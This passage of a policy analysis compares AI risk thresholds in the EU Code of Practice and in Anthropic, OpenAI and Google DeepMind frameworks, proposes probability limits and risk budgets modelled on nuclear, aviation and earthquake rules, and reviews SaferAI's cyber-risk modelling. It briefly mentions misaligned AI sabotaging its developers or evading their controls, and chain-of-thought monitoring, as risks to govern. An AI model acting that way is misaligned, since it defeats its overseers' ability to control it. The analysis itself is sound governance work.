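The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is more specific about how to build tiers. Signatories must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They define tiers for each risk by the model's capabilities, and may add its behavioural tendencies or estimates of the risk itself. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories must also justify their tiers, allow a safety margin, and forecast when their models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

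Unlike the compute thresholds, the Code requires signatories to estimate how likely a harm is, as well as how severe it would be. This matches the definition of risk in ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guidance for writers of safety standards. Ziosi and colleagues base much of their review on that guide.

The Code accepts risk estimates in words. Its examples include a plain score such as "moderate", a grid that pairs an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact, and a grid of percentages against damage in euros. A company can comply by using the plain score, but only the percentages could be plotted on a hazard curve.

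The Code also doesn't specify the largest acceptable probability, how much harm belongs in each tier, or the period over which to count it. If two companies each estimated a 3% chance per year that criminals would use their model in an attack costing €1 billion, one could call that "unlikely" and acceptable, and the other "possible" and unacceptable. The AI Office, which supervises them for the Commission, could question either company's reasoning, but the Code gives it no figure for deciding between them.

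### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, lists four capability thresholds. One covers AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic responds with filters on what the model will discuss, controls on who can bypass them, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and protection against theft of the model.

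Anthropic recommends that every developer in this position make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". Suppose the chance that such a team carries out a mass-casualty attack in a given year is one in 10,000 without the model and two in 10,000 with it. A company could call the increase significant because the risk has doubled, or insignificant because it has risen by only a hundredth of a percentage point. The recommendation doesn't specify which measure to use, so an outsider couldn't show that the company had chosen wrongly.

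The threshold for novel weapons is much more exact. It covers AI that can stand in for the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic suggests there might be hundreds of these specialists. The harm is an event at least as bad as COVID-19, and the baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The threshold therefore specifies an attacker, a size of harm and a baseline, but not the increase in probability that would trigger it, which an uplift threshold also needs.

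A third threshold concerns misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It applies when a system has enough access and autonomy that it could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to "substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". This threshold refers to a probability, but the policy has no figure for the current odds or for how much they would have to rise.

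The remaining threshold, for automated research, does have numbers. It is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase. Anthropic's example starts from a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in one year.

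This is the most measurable trigger in the policy, and its measurement is already disputed. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report of August put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures in the unredacted version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July. When an estimate is that close to the threshold, whether it has been crossed depends on the measurement error, and the policy does not specify how sure Anthropic has to be.

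On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold after all. According to Zinner, it based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on its current models. The policy allows this because it applies if Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling. Acting on a forecast also makes sense when measurements arrive late. But a forecast would naturally include a probability, and the filing gives neither the odds of a doubling nor a date.

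Crossing the line now commits Anthropic to less than it once did. In its previous policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". GovAI, a research group on AI governance, recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate measures in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if a careful developer stopped alone, it might leave the lead to careless ones.

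Anthropic now separates what it plans to do from what it recommends for the industry, and does not commit to following the recommendations if other developers don't. At the research threshold, it plans to log and monitor all its critical AI development, work on unusually ambitious security projects, and get outside review of its risk reports. Under an earthquake code, by contrast, a builder can't leave out the required steel because a neighbouring builder did. Anthropic would answer that another developer's AI can harm everyone, which is true, but it means that the requirements no longer depend on the tier alone.

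On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) said its new risk reports "quantify risk", but the main claims in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, are in words. For example, the report calls severe hidden misalignment that runs through all of a model's behaviour "very unlikely". It gives four supporting arguments and judges from each one separately that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Whether these four judgements together justify "very unlikely" depends on how much their evidence overlaps, which is hard for a reader to check from verbal labels.

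### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels for each danger it tracks. "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open unprecedented new ones. Before release, a model at High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at Critical also needs them during development.

For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's High tier if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with the tools available in 2021, but OpenAI gives no threshold for "meaningful". It could have specified, for example, that a model reaches High if it raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to more than 2%, and testers could have argued about whether a model did so.

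OpenAI sets a more exact threshold for AI that improves AI. A model reaches the Critical level in that category when it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains this for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, so a threefold speed-up would cross it but probably not OpenAI's. This comparison is rough because the two companies measure progress differently. Neither has published an estimate of how much more likely a catastrophe becomes when progress is two or five times as fast.

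In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply the Critical threshold for cyberattacks to a real model, Astra. After a few days of internal tests, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI decided that it had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

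"Cannot rule out" comes closer to a probability than anything in the written threshold. Someone who thought there was a one-in-a-million chance that Astra had the capability would presumably have ruled it out, but someone who thought the chance was 40% would not, so the cut-off lies somewhere between. A model with a 5% chance of being Critical would get the extra safeguards if the cut-off were 1%, but not if it were 10%.

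Anthropic had the same difficulty in February 2026, when it decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed an earlier research threshold. It wrote that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. In both cases the doubt was about whether a model had a capability, not how likely anyone was to do harm with it.

When OpenAI wrote the threshold for its top level, Critical, it had also not yet specified all the safeguards for that level, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI described tighter security for its research systems and wider monitoring of its models' written reasoning. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin,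 2026) reported that the monitoring added about 20% to computing costs and that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI was thus still working out part of what its top tier required when a model reached it, whereas an engineer who finds that a site belongs in category E can look up the rules for that category.

A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured evidence of safety before a certain kind of major training run continues. OpenAI describes a full safety case, like those in other safety-critical industries, as a goal. It considers the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

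### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind calls its triggers Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if the help it gives attackers with low to medium resources results in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

This wording depends on a calculation like the one Anterola and colleagues tried for cyberattacks, but the inputs are missing. Google DeepMind describes its levels as carrying a "heightened risk of severe harm", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* marks the company down for defining neither "heightened risk" nor "severe harm". For misaligned AI, the company calls its levels exploratory and declines to set criteria for acceptable risk.

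Google DeepMind's security requirements are firmer than its triggers. It matches capability levels to security levels from RAND, an American research organisation that grades protection by how capable an attacker it should stop. It also explains the pairings. For example, a thief with unrestricted access to a model that speeds up AI research could use it to build still more powerful models. Its safeguards against misuse are looser, as it lists measures that it "may" use.

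### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the research group SaferAI, compared the published frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. It used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Researchers marked each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, where 10% means the company barely acknowledges the matter and 50% means moderate coverage with important gaps. Two other researchers then checked all 780 marks for consistency.

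One criterion is whether a company states the risk it will accept as a combination of severity and probability, and no company does. Meta received 10% for saying it hopes its work will encourage research on quantifying risks, and OpenAI and Magic, a smaller developer, received 10% for partly quantifying severe harm. Across all the criteria on setting a risk tolerance, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. xAI sets a numerical limit for misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but gives no probability for it.

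Risk tolerance is part of the area SaferAI calls risk analysis and evaluation, which also covers capability thresholds, standards for safeguards and commitments to halt development:

| Company | Risk analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28% | 33% |
| Meta | 27% | 21% |
| Anthropic | 21% | 34% |
| Google DeepMind | 21% | 20% |
| xAI | 21% | 16% |
| G42 | 18% | 24% |
| Amazon | 16% | 18% |
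| Magic | 14% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 18% |
| NVIDIA | 11% | 16% |
| Naver | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 5% | 8% |

A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis. Companies could improve their governance mostly by adopting what competitors already do, but they would find little to copy for risk analysis. NVIDIA multiplies likelihood, severity and observability into a score, and Cohere rates the likelihood of various harms from "low" to "very high", but neither applies its method to a detailed account of how a harm would happen. No company sets a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for users who try to get around them.

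Some caution about the percentages is warranted. SaferAI took its criteria from a framework that some of the same researchers had based on industries with decades of practice, and it helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its policy. It judged companies on their written commitments, so a careful company with a brief policy would score badly. It also scored Anthropic's 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced. These limitations don't affect the finding about probabilities, which anyone can check by searching the policies for them.

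Where a scheme has no number, the probability column in the table below gives the nearest wording. Anthropic and OpenAI include time periods in their research triggers, but these measure the pace of progress rather than the time in which a harm might occur.

| Scheme | Trigger | Stated harm | Stated probability | Time period for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 training operations | "Systemic risk", with no figure | None | None |
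| California, New York and Illinois laws | More than 10^26 operations; revenue test for large developers | In California, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | None; in California, "foreseeable and material" | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Capability tiers that each company defines | Four kinds of risk, with no figure | Each company estimates its own, in numbers or words | None |
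| Anthropic | Help with weapons; potential for sabotage; doubled rate of AI progress | For novel weapons, at least as bad as COVID-19; otherwise "catastrophic" | None; "significantly more likely", "substantially higher odds" | None |
| OpenAI | High or Critical capability | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | None; "meaningful" assistance | None |
| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | "Severe", undefined | None; "additional expected harm" | None |

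## Choosing the harm and the acceptable probability

Anyone who adds a probability to an AI tier has to choose the event to count, the unit of exposure, the size of the harm and the limit itself. A complete rule might be: "The chance that someone uses this model in an attack that kills 1,000 or more people must not exceed 1 in 200,000 a year." The unit of exposure here is one model for one year. A company free to change any of these four choices could make the same model look safer.

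### The event and the unit of exposure

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. But a probability means little until someone specifies the event, as Gasiola, Cen and Zufall point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026). Their example is a forecast with a 40% chance of rain. If that means rain at some point in the day, the day is more likely than not to stay dry. If it means rain at any given moment, it will rain for about 40% of the day, and getting wet at some point is almost certain.

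For the same reason, an AI system can look safe or dangerous. A chatbot might have 36.5 million users who each have 1,000 conversations a year, with a 1 in 10 billion chance that any one conversation leads to a death.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| One conversation leads to a death | 1 in 10 billion |
| One user's conversations lead to a death within a year | 1 in 10 million |
| Anyone's conversations lead to a death within a year | 97% |

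The last figure comes from the Poisson distribution. The 36.5 billion conversations cause 3.65 deaths a year on average, so the chance of at least one death in a year is 1 − exp(−3.65).

A developer could truthfully report any of the three. Gasiola and colleagues call choosing the interpretation that leads to lighter rules "risk hacking", and the Act makes this possible. For example, the Act lists helping judges to interpret the law as a high-risk use, but a company can avoid the strict requirements by judging that its own system poses no significant risk. Neither the Commission's original impact assessment nor its later guidelines give a method for calculating that risk. A company could even count only the harms it has observed, which would give it a reason to collect less data. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which here would mean publishing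 the whole table.

The unit of exposure also determines whether the permitted harm grows with AI use. Under a limit per conversation, ten times as many conversations can cause ten times as many deaths without breaking the rule. A limit per model-year avoids this, because a more popular model has to be safer in each conversation, but the total permitted harm still grows with the number of models. Only a limit per country-year, or for the whole world, caps the total danger to the public. No single company can show compliance with such a limit, so someone has to divide it among companies.

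### Limits in other industries

In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan looked for examples to follow in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. Two of their figures for American nuclear power appear below, along with the aviation limit and a range that engineers used to check a proposed New Zealand earthquake standard.

| Field | Event | Highest acceptable probability |
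|---|---|---|
| US aviation | One kind of failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
| US nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| US nuclear power | Large release of radioactivity | 1 in 1 million per reactor-year |
| New Zealand buildings | Death of a given occupant in an earthquake | About 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 a year |

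The aviation limit is per flight hour and the limit on a large nuclear release is per year, so aviation's figure being a thousand times smaller doesn't make it a thousand times stricter. For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, one in a billion per hour is about 1 in 330,000 a year for each kind of failure. Aviation regulators assumed, rather arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 kinds of catastrophic failure, which together could reach 1 in 3,300 per aircraft-year. The limits also concern different events. Most people on board may die if an airliner can't land, whereas a reactor core can melt inside its containment building without killing anyone.

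The total risk also depends on the number of reactors. If a country had 100 reactors, slightly more than the United States has, and each was exactly at the core-damage limit, the chance of core damage at one or more of them would be 1% each year and 39% over 50 years.

Comparing limits is fairer when they concern the same event, such as the death of a particular person within a year. One of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals is that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden accidental death that someone living near the plant already faces. This limits the added risk to roughly 1 in 2 million a year, which is 2 to 20 times stricter than the New Zealand range.

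*Assessing the Life-Safety Risk for the Proposed Technical Specification (TS) 1170.5* (Hulsey, Elwood and colleagues, 2025) explains where the New Zealand range came from. The country has no official limit on fatality risk. Local councils' planning guidelines set the upper limit at 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10,000 a year, and criteria in other countries range from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. The working group on the new standard chose a range with deliberately imprecise limits. It then simulated many buildings that would meet the standard, assuming that a collapse kills one in ten of the people inside. On the same assumption, the American target of a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years gives each occupant a risk of about 1 in 50,000 a year, twice the top of the New Zealand range.

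The group wanted the mean and median risk to fall within its range and the 90th percentile to be ideally no higher than 1 in 50,000. Buildings designed for 500-year shaking typically met these targets. The group also watched the bottom of the range, because risks far below 1 in a million for many buildings would suggest that the standard was making construction needlessly expensive. An AI rule could also have a lower bound, below which regulators would relax the requirements.

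### Individual and societal risk

All these figures for a given person measure individual risk. They don't show how many people might die at once.

For AI catastrophes, individual risk can be misleading. In a country of 300 million people, a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 gives the average resident a risk of about 1 in 3 billion a year. That individual risk would easily pass the New Zealand test, but a government might reasonably refuse to accept that chance of losing 1,000 people at once.

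Societal risk is the likelihood of events that kill many people at once. Earthquake codes allow for it by setting stricter requirements for crowded buildings. In New Zealand, a building that holds many people has to withstand shaking expected on average once in 1,000 years, instead of once in 500. Hulsey and colleagues found that this has the same effect as lowering the tolerable risk for each occupant.

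Regulators of hazardous industries often draw a limit on a graph of F, the yearly frequency of accidents with N or more deaths, against N. The acceptable region lies below a line of the form:

F = C / N^α

C sets the height of the line, and α sets how quickly the limit tightens as accidents get larger. If α is 1, an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be ten times rarer. If α is 2, as in Dutch guidance on hazardous plants, it has to be a hundred times rarer.

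Britain's Health and Safety Executive supplied a point for such a line in 2001. It proposed to treat an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if a single industrial activity makes it more likely than 1 in 5,000 a year. Extending that point with each value of α gives:

| Deaths in one event | Limit if α = 1 | Limit if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
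| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 5,000 or more | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50 million |
| 50,000 or more | 1 in 5 million | 1 in 5 billion |

Nobody has adopted these limits for AI. A legislature that drew one line could use it to set the limit for every size of harm. California's law starts at 50 deaths, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands. On the α = 1 line, the probability limit for harm at OpenAI's threshold would therefore have to be roughly a hundred times stricter than the limit at California's.

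### Harm floors

California's SB 53 sets only the size of the harm: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic used similar figures in a draft federal bill that it circulated among lawmakers and that leaked in October 2026. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block the release of a model found to "imminently risk" harm of that size. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge to block the model.

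TechSpot ridiculed the floor, joking that killing 49 people and causing $999 million of damage apparently "isn't really a problem". Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that some critics said the bill would let technology firms dictate acceptable body counts. Neely (2026) sensibly argued in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that a threshold for one power to block a release does not imply that smaller harms are acceptable, and that other laws can deal with those harms.

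However, the draft would also remove some of the other laws. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, it would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The judge would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft didn't tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quoted a statement in which Cimino also said the draft left out some things the company would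 like to see in law. Mowshowitz thought Cimino was offering to fix details and had missed the bill's central problem.

A floor on harm leaves the acceptable probability unset. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of enabling an attack that kills 40 people next month, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of enabling an attack that kills 60. The expected toll is 36 deaths for the first and 0.00006 for the second, but only the second attack is above the floor. Whether the government could block the second model depends on whether a one-in-a-million chance counts as an imminent risk. "Imminently" suggests timing more than likelihood, so each judge would have to choose a probability threshold. Hashim adds that the draft would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for what counts as a safe model, so the department could not set the threshold either.

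Still, regulators have a good reason to settle the size of the harm first. Gasiola and colleagues warn that multiplying probability by severity can make an extreme but unlikely harm look minor. They describe a "severity-first" method, in which a regulator picks out the systems that could do the most harm and only then spends money on estimating probabilities. A regulator who screened for probability first would discard rare catastrophes before considering their size. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act already puts severity first, since it bans some uses of AI regardless of how likely the harm is. SB 53 and the draft bill take the first step of the severity-first method, but the second step needs a number and they give only a word ("material" or "imminently").

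SB 53 applies its floor to each incident separately, so a thousand incidents with ten deaths each would never reach it. The law also sets the floor at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, which implicitly values each death or serious injury at about $20 million. Some harms can't be converted into money this way. The Commission said in its impact assessment for the AI Act that it couldn't put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking such harms by severity instead.

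### Absolute limits and limits on added risk

An absolute limit caps the total probability of a harm, whatever its cause. A limit on added risk caps only a model's uplift.

Developers have a fair argument for being judged on the risk their models add. Terrorists could try to make biological weapons long before chatbots existed. If that risk already exceeded an absolute limit, the limit would forbid every new model, even one that reduced the risk by helping doctors detect outbreaks. A limit on added risk would allow that model.

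The trouble is that the baseline can rise with each release. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 in 10,000, and each new model is allowed to raise it by up to 10% compared with a world that has only the models already available. If 20 releases each raise it by the full 10%, the chance becomes about 1 in 1,500, or 6.7 times as high (1.1^20), even though every company has obeyed the rule.

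The nuclear safety goal also limits added risk, but it avoids this problem because its baseline is the risk of sudden death from other accidents, such as car crashes and falls, which building another reactor hardly changes. With AI, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one.

Companies can prevent the drift by fixing the date of comparison. OpenAI compares new models with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, compares them with the best models of 2023. A company then has to count all the help its new model gives beyond what people had in that year, even if competitors' models already give the same help. Though this seems harsh on a company whose withdrawal would change nothing, exempting such companies could exempt every developer. If 20 equally capable models are available and an attacker needs only one, withdrawing any single model changes nothing, although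 together the 20 models cause the whole increase in risk. Even with a fixed date, a limit on each model doesn't cap the total risk when the number of models can grow.

### Dividing a risk budget

Earthquake codes set no national limit on how many buildings may collapse each year. The American collapse target applies to each building separately, which works because a building mainly endangers the people in or near it. A new AI model, however, can increase the danger for everyone, including people who never use it.

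A government could therefore set a limit for society and share it out as a risk budget. If it accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an AI-enabled attack that kills 1,000 or more people, and 20 models are in use, equal shares give each model:

(1/10,000) ÷ 20 = 1/200,000 a year

That is the limit in the sample rule at the start of this section. Aviation regulators reached their figure the same way. They allowed a total probability of 1 in 10 million per flight-hour for catastrophic system failures, assumed there were 100 kinds of such failure, and divided to get 1 in a billion for each.

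The division is only right if the models' risks simply add, meaning that each model brings its own separate chance of an attack. At such low probabilities the sum is then almost exact. The risks may not add, for several reasons:

- Models can be substitutes. If an attacker would have used any of the 20, adding up the risk that each would pose alone counts the same attack up to 20 times.
- Attackers can combine models, for instance by getting one to do a step that another refuses. The total can then be larger than the sum of the risks measured one model at a time.
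- Models trained in similar ways may share a hidden flaw. Failures would then come together, so there would be fewer separate disasters, but each could be worse.

The number of models can also change. With 40 models, each share falls to 1 in 400,000, and a model that passed last year may fail this year without having changed. People can also go on using a downloaded model long after its developer has replaced it, so its share can never be reassigned. A regulator might reserve part of the budget for new models and for models outside its control. Britain would have to reserve a large part. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that companies based in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, develop most of the leading models.

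Equal shares of the risk budget are simple but hard to defend if one model does medical research for millions of people and another writes advertising copy. A regulator could give larger shares to models with greater benefits, but companies would lobby for more. Deriving capability thresholds from a model's share is a separate task.

### A political choice

One objection to explicit limits is that a figure like 1 in 200,000 makes the political choice of how many deaths to risk look like engineering. The history of earthquake codes supports this. Luco and colleagues based the American collapse target on what buildings in the western states already achieved, and the New Zealand group based its range on other people's. Neither figure follows from seismology. Gasiola and colleagues describe even the method of calculation as political, because an official can use a pessimistic estimate of an uncertain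 probability to protect the public or an optimistic one to spare companies from regulation. A single probability also does not show who profits from the risk and who bears it.

These are reasons to argue about the number, but a law that omits it still accepts some risk. California's legislature accepted some chance of mass death when it wrote "material", and voters can't find out how much. If the law set a limit of 1 in 200,000, an opponent could demand 1 in 2 million, or ask why people near an AI company's customers should have less protection than people near a reactor. New Zealand's engineers can have that argument because they published their range and its sources.

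Readers can tell how much harm a probability limit accepts only if the limit specifies the event and the unit of exposure. For example, a limit of one death per million conversations would allow 36,500 deaths a year from the chatbot described earlier.

Another question is who should make these choices. Neely warns that a company writing its own rules tends to set standards it can meet. In the four industries that Behrens and Özcan studied, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable and companies must show that they stay within it, whereas AI companies mostly do both.

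British MPs want that to change. In its November 2026 report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, the first being that it does not define acceptable harms or risk thresholds. The committee concluded that the government must make the decision, accountable to Parliament and informed by research institutions. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced principles for AI safety. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, says in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that many of them were already in the report.

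Britain would also need legislation to enforce a threshold, because it has no law on frontier AI safety. Its AI Security Institute is not a regulator and tests models only with the companies' voluntary cooperation. The committee listed the lack of power to restrict or halt a model's deployment as another of the ten gaps. Until Parliament grants that power, a company could still release a model that exceeds a published threshold.

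## Estimating how likely AI-enabled harm is

A limit such as 1 in 200,000 a year is only useful if someone can estimate whether a model's risk exceeds it. For earthquakes, USGS can draw on a catalogue of more than 66,000 past events, but nobody has a catalogue of AI-enabled catastrophes. Analysts have mostly estimated the risk of cyberattacks by combining smaller quantities that experts can judge, and the risk of biological weapons by asking experts for the final probability. The resulting estimates are not yet reliable enough to decide whether a model meets a legal limit.

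### Building a rate from its parts

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out SaferAI's six-step method for estimating AI risk. Most of the steps have a counterpart in Cornell's method for earthquakes:

| SaferAI's step | Nearest step for earthquakes |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose scenarios, each with an attacker, a target and a way of attacking | List the faults and other earthquake sources |
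| 2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, their attempts, the chance of success and the loss per success | Separate the rate of earthquakes, the spread of shaking to the site and the damage there |
| 3. Estimate each factor for attackers who get no real help from AI | Estimate rates from past earthquakes |
| 4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as test scores | None |
| 5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had AI with a given score | None |
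| 6. Combine the estimates by repeated random sampling | Calculate the hazard integral and average over the logic tree |

Steps 4 and 5 have no counterpart in seismology because new technology does not change how often natural earthquakes occur. The closest equivalent is earthquakes caused by wastewater injection, which the USGS leaves out of its long-term model. For AI, the main thing to estimate is how much the rate of harm changes.

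For each scenario, the method multiplies four factors:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × loss per success

Multiplying the number of attackers by the number of attempts each makes per year gives the yearly number of attacks, which corresponds to the yearly rate of earthquakes at a source. The chance that an attack succeeds corresponds to the equation for how shaking spreads, since it determines how much of what starts at the source reaches the target. The loss per successful attack corresponds to earthquake damage, which engineers calculate separately from the hazard. The product of all four factors is therefore what earthquake engineers call a risk rather than a hazard.

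Anterola and colleagues multiplied similar quantities, but SaferAI breaks the chance of success down further. To lock a company's files, a criminal may have to get into its network, gain administrator access and then spread to other machines. SaferAI takes these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under 14 goals. Experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds, assuming the previous one worked, and the analyst multiplies the results. If the three steps have chances of 20%, 10% and 5%, the attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding.

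This assumes that every step is necessary and either succeeds completely or fails completely. Real attackers sometimes steal only half of what they came for, or get in but leave traces that help the police.

### A worked estimate

Suppose 50 criminal groups can carry out a certain type of attack. Each group tries it four times a year, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, which makes 0.2 successes a year. If 2% of successes cost more than $1 billion, attacks of that size happen 0.004 times a year, or once in 250 years on average. An AI model then becomes available that raises all four numbers:

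| Quantity | Without AI | Uplift factor | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 50 | 1.2 | 60 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.1% | 2 | 0.2% |
| Chance that a success costs over $1 billion | 2% | 1.5 | 3% |
| Attacks costing over $1 billion per year | 0.004 | 5.4 | 0.0216 |

Under the Poisson law, the chance of at least one such attack in a year is 1 − exp(−0.0216), or about 2.1%, compared with 0.4% without AI, an uplift of about 1.7 percentage points. None of the four quantities more than doubled, but together they made the attack more than five times as frequent. A company that tested only whether its model helps attempts succeed would find a doubling and miss the rest of the increase.

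This gives one point on a hazard curve. To draw the whole curve, an analyst would repeat the last step for losses above $100 million, $10 billion and so on, then add up the rates from every type of attack.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies SaferAI's method to nine scenarios. The attackers range from an amateur who tricks companies into paying invoices to the wrong account, to a leading state's hackers stealing secrets. Two scenarios involve ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. One targets small firms and the other large ones, to test whether AI lets criminals take on bigger victims. Another two make the same comparison for sabotage of infrastructure.

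The researchers measured AI capability with two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 competition-style hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty, then asked what each factor would be if attackers had AI that could do every task up to a given point in the ranking.

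Nine of the 43 invited cybersecurity experts agreed to take part. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts then discussed their answers in a session led by superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and estimated everything again. Each expert made 50 such estimates per round for a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small firm. SaferAI's summary of the work, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, reports that assessing that scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

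To combine the answers, a computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from the ranges that expert gave, and multiplies the values, repeating this many times. This is in effect a logic tree with nine equally weighted branches, one for each expert. Like the earthquake version, it has the weakness that a few high estimates can pull up the mean. For AI, at least three-quarters of the computer's results were below the mean risk.

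For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. In the small-firm ransomware scenario, where these simulated experts could be compared directly with human ones, their probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70%. Multiplying two quantities that are each 70% too low gives a product that is 91% too low, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times that of the simulated experts.

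In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher with the best AI of late 2025 than without AI. They rose by the largest proportion for amateur phishing, because AI could already write personalised emails and gather information about victims. The estimates were higher still for AI that could do every task in both benchmarks. OpenAI's Astra can now find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, so these higher estimates are probably more relevant today.

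The count of seven in nine is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help attackers noticeably. The nine are not a fair sample of all cyberattacks. The two exceptions, ransomware against large firms and espionage by a leading state, are also doubtful. The simulated experts thought current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but part of the fall came from how the experts expressed uncertainty.

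For quantities, the method uses a distribution whose mean is:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

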